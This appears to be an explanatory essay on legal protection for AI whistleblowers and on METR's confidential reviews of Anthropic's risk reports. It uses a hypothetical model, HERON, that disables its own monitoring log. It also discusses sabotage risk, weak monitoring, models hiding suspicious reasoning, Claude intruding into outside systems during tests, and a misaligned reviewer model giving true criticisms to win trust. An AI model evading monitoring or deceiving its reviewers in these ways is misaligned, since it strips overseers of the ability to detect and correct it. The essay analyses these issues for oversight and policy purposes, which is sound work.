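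A covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, even if she turns out to be wrong. It would be odd for a court to fault her for not knowing what was in pages her employer had hidden from her. But she would still have to show how a disabled log could lead to a catastrophe. An evaluator might manage this if she knew that HERON could change a power company's software, but probably not if she knew only that it repaired internal programs.

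The threshold excludes some serious cases. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company that discovers its new model can carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that staff consider easy to evade and publicly misrepresents its test results. Writing before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee who reported this to the government would have any legal recourse if the company fired her. Tens of millions of dollars is far below SB 53's threshold, so to be protected she would have to argue that the attacks could injure more than 50 people or that the misrepresentation itself broke the law.

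The second ground, a breach of SB 53, does not require a potential catastrophe. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make misleading statements about whether they do. If HERON's developer promised in its framework to log everything its internal models do, the engineer's page is some evidence that the developer is breaking that promise.

The engineer may also be protected if her job falls outside SB 53's definition of a covered employee. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that California's general whistleblowing law covers employees in every role and industry, but only when they report a suspected breach of the law. Since SB 53 made it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own framework, an employee outside the definition could probably report a suspected breach of SB 53 under the general law. For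 the engineer, this looks like a stronger claim than one based on the danger.

Contractors are worse off because the general law excludes them too. The Institute for Law & AI points out that developers often use contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), so some of the people most likely to find a danger have the least protection. The institute considers New York's general law broader because it extends beyond employees and covers serious dangers to the public as well as lawbreaking.

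Protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. An evaluator could tell her own manager about HERON even if he was not on the list. She could not safely tell a journalist, a nonprofit, or a colleague who was the best expert on models that evade monitoring but had no authority to investigate or correct the problem.

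### The anonymous channel and the board

The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. To use it, an employee needs a belief held "in good faith", which is slightly easier to meet than reasonable cause. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, officers and directors must also receive quarterly summaries of the reports and responses, except any officer or director whom a report accuses.

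The requirement for a quarterly summary is the most useful of these rules for internal oversight. OpenAI's directors in 2023 depended on the chief executive for nearly everything they knew, and had SB 53 been in force, he could not lawfully have kept such a summary from them. But directors may wait almost three months to learn of a report made just after the last summary, and whoever writes the summary can shorten it until it mentions only irregular logging, as the HERON memo did.

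AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's January policy contained no explicit commitment to the monthly updates, quarterly summaries or annual notice of rights that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may still provide them. It also noted that the policy does not limit the anonymous channel to covered employees, and praised OpenAI for apparently treating everyone as covered. That would let the engineer use the hotline, but it would not oblige a court to treat her as a covered employee if she later sued.

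An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and her lawyers' fees, according to Greenberg Traurig. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing, so a lawsuit and the publicity around it probably deter it more.

Illinois has copied much of this in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the law also covers only a "covered employee", uses the same two grounds and requires an anonymous channel with monthly updates. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, and an auditor with access to the whole HERON report could check the engineer's suspicion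 in an afternoon.

### Protection in Europe

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law, including, since August 2026, the AI Act. It protects a much wider group than SB 53 does. It covers anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants, whether or not their job involved safety.

She would need reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that it concerned a breach the directive covers. Reasonable suspicion is enough, so she does not need the missing pages. Identifying a breach is harder, because the AI Act mainly regulates models that a company puts on the EU market and may not cover a model that only repairs its developer's own software. If she reasonably but wrongly believed that the act applied, she should still qualify for protection. The European appendix to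 OpenAI's policy likewise covers good-faith reports even when it is uncertain how the law applies.

The EU Whistleblower Directive lets staff report either internally or to a public authority. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a secure online tool in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports. Staff outside Europe can use it too, but an engineer in San Francisco who was fired for reporting would have trouble enforcing European employment protection against an American employer.

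European law also lets an employee disclose a breach publicly, including to the press, if the authorities failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if she reasonably expects an authority to expose her to retaliation or let someone destroy the evidence. This resembles the fourth principle of "A Right to Warn", except that a court decides whether the earlier channels failed. She is also not liable for revealing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to expose the breach.

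The Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI whether its policy protected people who went to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups after internal channels had failed. OpenAI chose the answer "full" but mentioned only government agencies in its accompanying note. Outside the European appendix, its policy does not protect people who talk to journalists.

### Giving trade secrets to the government

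Someone who keeps her job after reporting may still fear a lawsuit over the documents she handed over. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US federal law from 2016, gives her immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if she reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The immunity also covers secrets she includes in a lawsuit, if the documents containing them are filed under seal.

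The immunity applies to any individual, whatever their job, but it depends on their purpose. The engineer should have immunity if she sends the page to the attorney general because she suspects a breach of SB 53. She may not have it if she suspects no breach and sends the page because the model frightens her. SB 53 has therefore made this older law more useful by making some dangerous conduct unlawful.

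The immunity also does not stop an employer from dismissing her or excuse breaking into a system, so she could not use it to justify taking the remaining pages with someone else's password. It covers disclosure to her own lawyer, but not to a newspaper or an independent expert. Her lawyer can judge whether the page suggests a breach before any agency sees it. AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, which is particularly good advice for someone holding a confidential document. The company's lawyers are no substitute because they represent the company.

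### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Late in 2025, Transformer judged that new federal protection was unlikely in the short term because the Trump administration was more interested in preventing states from regulating AI. Congress had not enacted the bill by January 2026, when AIWI assessed OpenAI's policy.

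The bill would fill the gap that matters most to the engineer by protecting reports that a company failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. Bullock and Arnold consider this protection the bill's most important feature, because law tends to lag behind new technology. Federal employees and railway workers already have similar protection. The bill would also make any contract that waived these rights unenforceable, including the kind of exit agreement that OpenAI once used.

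Her page is specific, since it gives a model, a behaviour and a count. But she doesn't know what HERON can reach while nobody is watching, so she can't tell whether the danger is substantial. She also has to say something about the company's response, which a compartment may hide even better than the danger. The missing pages could show that the developer suspended HERON the next morning. If she first reports internally and hears nothing for a month, she has better reason to believe that the company is not dealing with the danger.

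The bill might still not protect staff who report unusual worries. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that "public health" might cover some catastrophic risks but would less clearly cover others, such as AI that is extremely good at persuasion. Bullock and Arnold also expect the bill not to cover highly speculative fears about the future.

The bill would separately protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. It also covers internal reports, so Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's directors would probably have qualified, but the document he later sent to three outside researchers would not have.

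The table compares the engineer with a safety evaluator who has the same page. The first two outcome columns assume a confidential report to a government agency with the power to act on it.

| Rule | The engineer | The evaluator | Either, if she goes to a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Doubtful, because of her job | Protection if she reasonably suspects a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | None |
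| California's general law | Protection if she reasonably suspects a breach of the law | The same | None |
| EU directive, for staff in Europe | Protection if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | The same | Protection in a few situations |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Immunity from trade-secret claims if she is reporting a suspected breach of the law | The same | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if enacted | Protection if the danger is substantial and specific | The same | None |

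The engineer would do best to consult a lawyer, look for a promise in the company's published framework that the company appears from the page to have broken, and report the apparent breach to the attorney general. If she brings the attorney general only a general fear about the model, she may have no protection under any of the American laws in the table that are already in force.

### Employers' fear for their secrets

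Executives worry that broad protection would let staff release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Bullock and Arnold, who support the federal bill, accept that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors without punishment. An employee who has seen only one page may also be wrong, and if she publishes a secret, nobody can undo the disclosure. A thief who expects to be caught could file a complaint first, to claim later that he was gathering evidence.

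Most of this objection concerns who receives the information, and the laws already limit protection to certain recipients. None of them protects an employee who sends a file to a competitor, whatever she believed. The would-be thief could claim protection for what he told the attorney general, but not for selling a copy. Bullock and Arnold also point out that the federal bill would only require companies not to retaliate. They cite the SEC's programme, which has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012. Those awards are good evidence that confidential reports can be valuable to a regulator, but they don't show how often company secrets leaked in the process.

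The objection is stronger against public disclosure, where the employee alone decides what to make public, but it also has some force against reports to government. An attorney general who held complaints from staff at every leading developer would have a record of the developers' weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service would want. An agency can reduce this risk by compartmentalizing the complaints itself, keeping few documents and restricting who reads them.

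The risk to secrets also depends on what a report has to contain. Knowing that HERON switched off its log in 9 of 300 runs would not let anyone build or steal it. A researcher who believed that a new training method was making models deceptive would have a harder choice, because the method might be very valuable to a rival. She could describe the behaviour and name the method without explaining how it works, and the agency could ask the company for the rest.

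AIWI's Third Opinion service is for insiders who are not sure they have anything to report. They can anonymously ask an independent expert a question without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether a model that switches off its own log during routine work is a serious warning sign. The expert would probably say yes, but could not tell her whether somebody had instructed HERON to do it. None of these laws entitles her to see the other pages. The attorney general could demand them from the company, but only if someone in that office found her one page convincing enough to do so.

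## What reviewers with access to confidential material found

The engineer with one page of the HERON report cannot tell whether the other pages explain what she saw, but a reviewer with the whole report could. Since August 2025, METR has read the confidential versions of several of Anthropic's risk assessments and published its opinion of what the company removed from the public versions. These reviews are the most direct test available of whether secrecy hides anything that matters to risk. METR found very little of this kind in the early reviews, but those from autumn 2026 were less reassuring.

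### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by four criteria, which appear in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025):

- Scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much of it.
- Justification: whether the company's public reason for removing the text is a good one.
- Balance: whether the redaction is a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in knowing.
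- Materiality: whether the missing text bears on any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report.

Suppose HERON's developer publishes a report claiming that its monitoring is reliable, and removes two sentences as intellectual property, one describing the training recipe and one reporting the 9 runs in 300. Only the recipe is intellectual property. The 9 runs are material because they undermine the claim about monitoring. The recipe may be material too, if it rewards the model for finishing quickly. Even then, the company could be justified in redacting it to hide it from competitors.

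METR found two such redactions in 2025. In a pilot report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotaging work in ways that led to a catastrophe. To judge this, METR wanted to know how big a step Opus 4 was from the previous model. Anthropic gave it an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR relied on both but agreed that competitors could benefit from them. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic noted in the public version that it had shared the estimate, so readers at least knew that METR's agreement with the report rested partly on a number they could not see.

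METR also received an internal critique of the report, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and written and spoken answers to its questions. It could not directly verify the compute estimates. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication but changed nothing. Access was also compartmentalized within METR, where at first only a small team could see the material.

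METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. A company can leave a fact out of a report without lying, but it cannot honestly confirm that statement if it has left out something essential, so this method would be useful inside a company too. METR was not allowed to publish Anthropic's answers.

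### Five redactions in March 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Opus 4.6. METR read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and applied the same tests to them in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety redaction also concerned operational security. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although part of one could have been published with little downside. None of the five had much influence on METR's conclusions.

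That is good evidence that Anthropic was not using redactions to hide bad news in this report. But the tests covered only text that Anthropic had written into the report and then removed. METR also asked more than two dozen questions, and it did not assess whether each answer should have been in the report. Several of those answers changed its opinion:

- Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. The scan had failed to run on 4% of them, though staff had done a basic check of those by hand.
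- An experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious tasks unnoticed had flaws, and had probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments.
- The changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 were plausibly large enough that good behaviour by the older model was not strong evidence about the newer one. Anthropic's report had argued that the two models were similar.

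METR had to reword only the last of these points when Anthropic reviewed its text, and it said the lost detail did not support any of its main conclusions. Overall, the private answers helped Anthropic at least as much as they hurt it. METR withdrew or downgraded several criticisms after reading them, which shows that publishing too little can make a company look worse as well as better.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said its confidence was based partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of a model used only inside the company would not have that evidence, so they would rely more on confidential material.

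METR got a similar result when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions covered details of a checklist like Anthropic's, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

Reviewers with access to confidential material sometimes disagree with the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) rejected the argument in Anthropic's February report that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR had seen additional confidential material and still thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

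### Four companies in one report

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw reasoning, which is the text they produce while working towards an answer. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving.

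METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent each company a draft a week before publication, for information only, and made minor edits in response to comments.

METR stated that, unless the report said otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It acknowledged relying on judgment, mentioning a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant and letting companies remove a number of interesting supporting details without a note. It also said it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, explaining that it needs good relationships with them to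 do its work.

Companies could also leave the exercise silently at any point before they approved the disclosure of any confidential information. Four companies finished, but readers cannot know whether another started and withdrew. A company with an embarrassing private report would have the most reason to leave, so the published findings may make the industry look better than it is. The option to leave might also have given the companies that stayed some influence over METR. METR offered these terms to get a pilot started, which is reasonable, since the four companies might not otherwise have given the same outsider access to their internal models. It said that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

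### Claude's review of the August 2026 report

Anthropic had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the draft of its August 2026 Risk Report. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model produced its review in 24 minutes, and Anthropic published it with the report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

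The review called the assessment of misalignment candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. One part was more reassuring than the full record supported. The argument relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but that mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into training. Anthropic had also fully redacted an incident that the review considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, although the company could have published a version without the sensitive details.

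Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it went ahead with publication. It is unclear from this reply whether the public will ever get an account of the incident.

The reviewer was Mythos 5, one of the two models that the assessment mainly covered. It disclosed at the start that it had a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. A misaligned Mythos 5 might well try to convince readers that it was aligned, so its praise is nearly worthless as evidence. The conflict does little to weaken its criticisms, which people can check and which Anthropic accepted. However, a clever misaligned model could still make a few true criticisms to gain trust and leave out a worse one.

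Twenty-four minutes is less absurd for a review by an AI than for one by a person, but it was hardly long enough to establish that nothing else was missing. The AI's access is more interesting, because staff argue on Slack about things that never reach a finished report. The review disclosed one such argument, in which senior people disagreed about raising the company's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A human auditor with the same access would not have the AI's conflict of interest, but would need weeks.

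### Withheld evidence about monitoring

Two months later, METR reviewed the same assessment of misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the confidential version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

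METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring, one of its main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March, by contrast, the withheld text had hardly affected METR's view.

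The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had removed different kinds of information in the two cases. Most of the redacted passages in March contained intellectual property, which can be valuable to a competitor but of little use to the public in judging danger. The examples withheld from the August report were evidence about how well a safeguard worked. One of them may have been the incident that Claude's review recommended publishing, but this can't be determined from public information.

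The conflict between secrecy and review will probably get worse as models become more capable. While models are too weak to do much harm, a reviewer can agree that the risk is low without relying heavily on monitoring. For more capable models, the argument that the risk is low has to rest more on monitoring, and a developer has a real security reason to hide how its monitors fail. It could still publish how often they failed and how serious the failures were.

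### A conclusion without its evidence

METR's largest review at Anthropic lasted from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

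The public cannot properly check that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and it could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

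Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, because a rival that knew where Anthropic's research was stuck and which methods had helped most could spend its own money better. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out a difference between the two versions of the August report that this reason does much less to justify. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

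The public sentence left out how close and how uncertain the estimate was, though it was not false. Those details would hardly help a competitor build a better model. They are also relevant to Anthropic's own policy, which has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

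The table separates Anthropic's power to edit METR's review from the effect of what Anthropic had withheld from the public, because the two are easy to confuse.

| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over METR's text | Effect of the withheld material |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Full report, internal critique, answers to questions, one staff interview | Check before publication; no changes | Two redactions mattered, both justified |
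| March 2026, sabotage | Full report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto; one point reworded | Little influence on conclusions |
| October 2026, misalignment | Full report only | Veto; nothing removed | Monitoring looked weaker than in public |
| November 2026, speed of research | Full report, extensive internal data, about fifteen interviews | Could redact anything non-public | Public lost most of the best evidence |

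A review that Anthropic redacted heavily can be at least as informative as one it left untouched. The October 2026 reviewers saw only one document, so their review contained less that Anthropic might want to remove. In November, METR saw far more but could publish a smaller share of it. The public still learned more about the speed of Anthropic's research than it would have from the August report alone, but it had to trust METR's judgment.

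### Problems the company had not noticed

Some of the most useful discoveries concerned information that Anthropic had without realizing it. In 2025, Anthropic told METR that it had put only negligible pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning during training. Such pressure matters because a model trained to avoid suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

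Anthropic made a similar discovery in August 2026 while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It had already searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and had disclosed three. Staff then found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In both cases the company found the problem itself, but only because of an outsider's request.

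Other problems went unnoticed for longer. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so nobody received an alert. Anthropic later found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations its staff read.

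Comparing the redacted and unredacted text could not have revealed this, because Anthropic's February report had not considered those platforms. A reviewer would have needed to examine the systems themselves or talk to someone who ran them. As far as outsiders can tell, secrecy did not cause the omission. Anthropic has since changed its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

### What staff tell reviewers

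Even if no one tells her to keep quiet, an employee may withhold information from a reviewer for many of the same reasons that stop her from reporting a danger. She may not know whether the nondisclosure agreement for her compartment lets her talk to METR. If the company reads METR's draft before publication, a detail that only five people knew could identify her. She may also own shares in the company and expect an alarming review to lower their value.

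In 2025, METR tried to get around the problem by asking to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to its checklist. Anthropic invited volunteers through Slack and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. METR also asked Anthropic to let staff read the answers, so that someone might notice a mistake. These are good precautions, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That person's beliefs did not substantially conflict with the company's answers. METR also asked whether anyone had used the whistleblowing channels to report a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage. Anthropic said no one had, but that answer could not account for people who were unwilling to make a formal report.

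In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether Opus 4.6, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none thought so. Three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and did not consider such a small survey a reliable way to notice new abilities. Because Anthropic was asking the questions, the survey is not direct evidence of how staff behave in front of outsiders, but it is a reason for caution about any interview whose contents get back to the employer.

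Compartments make the number of interviews matter more. Suppose that 60 people in a company of 3,000 know about HERON, and that a reviewer picks employees at random. With one interview, she has a 2% chance of meeting someone who knows. With fifteen, the chance is 26%, but her chance of being told about HERON is only 14% if half of those who know would not tell her. A real reviewer would do better by choosing people whose work is relevant, if she knows which projects exist. It would help even more to have a list of all the compartments, her own choice of people from each, and a written promise from the company that employees' nondisclosure agreements do not apply to what they tell her.

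### Who sets the terms

All of these reviews depended on the company's consent. Anthropic chose METR, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and too many personal ties to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. During the autumn review, one member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

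These ties are a good reason to want other reviewers, but METR has not behaved like a captured reviewer. It rejected the argument about automated research in May and made the redactions a prominent part of its findings in November, while acknowledging that such criticism could lead to it losing access. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used free computing. Anthropic has also engaged other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used their power to request an outside review by the time the August report came out.

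Companies also control what a reviewer may examine. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as protecting commercially sensitive figures, but outsiders cannot distinguish that from an attempt to avoid a bad result. METR was able to disclose this cancellation, but outsiders would not have known if a company had silently left the spring exercise.

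Reviews tend to arrive late as well. The August report described Anthropic's models as of July 15. METR published its two reviews of that report 97 and 113 days later. By then, the company could have been using newer models for months. A late review can still improve the next report, but it cannot help a safety committee decide whether to start using a model. An internal audit team like the one Schuett proposes would be there when the committee met, but it would be less independent of the company.

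In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, which is a step towards a permanent reviewer. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems about as well as the company does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-member METR team has company equipment and a place to work, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Because they work in the building, the team members can hear about a project that nobody thought to put in a report. They will also make friends there, which strengthens Gyges's objection over time.

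The access at OpenAI was shorter. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the July 2026 version of the system that monitored the company's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses. OpenAI has said it fixed those affecting the system in use. METR has not verified the fixes and would need OpenAI's permission to do so.
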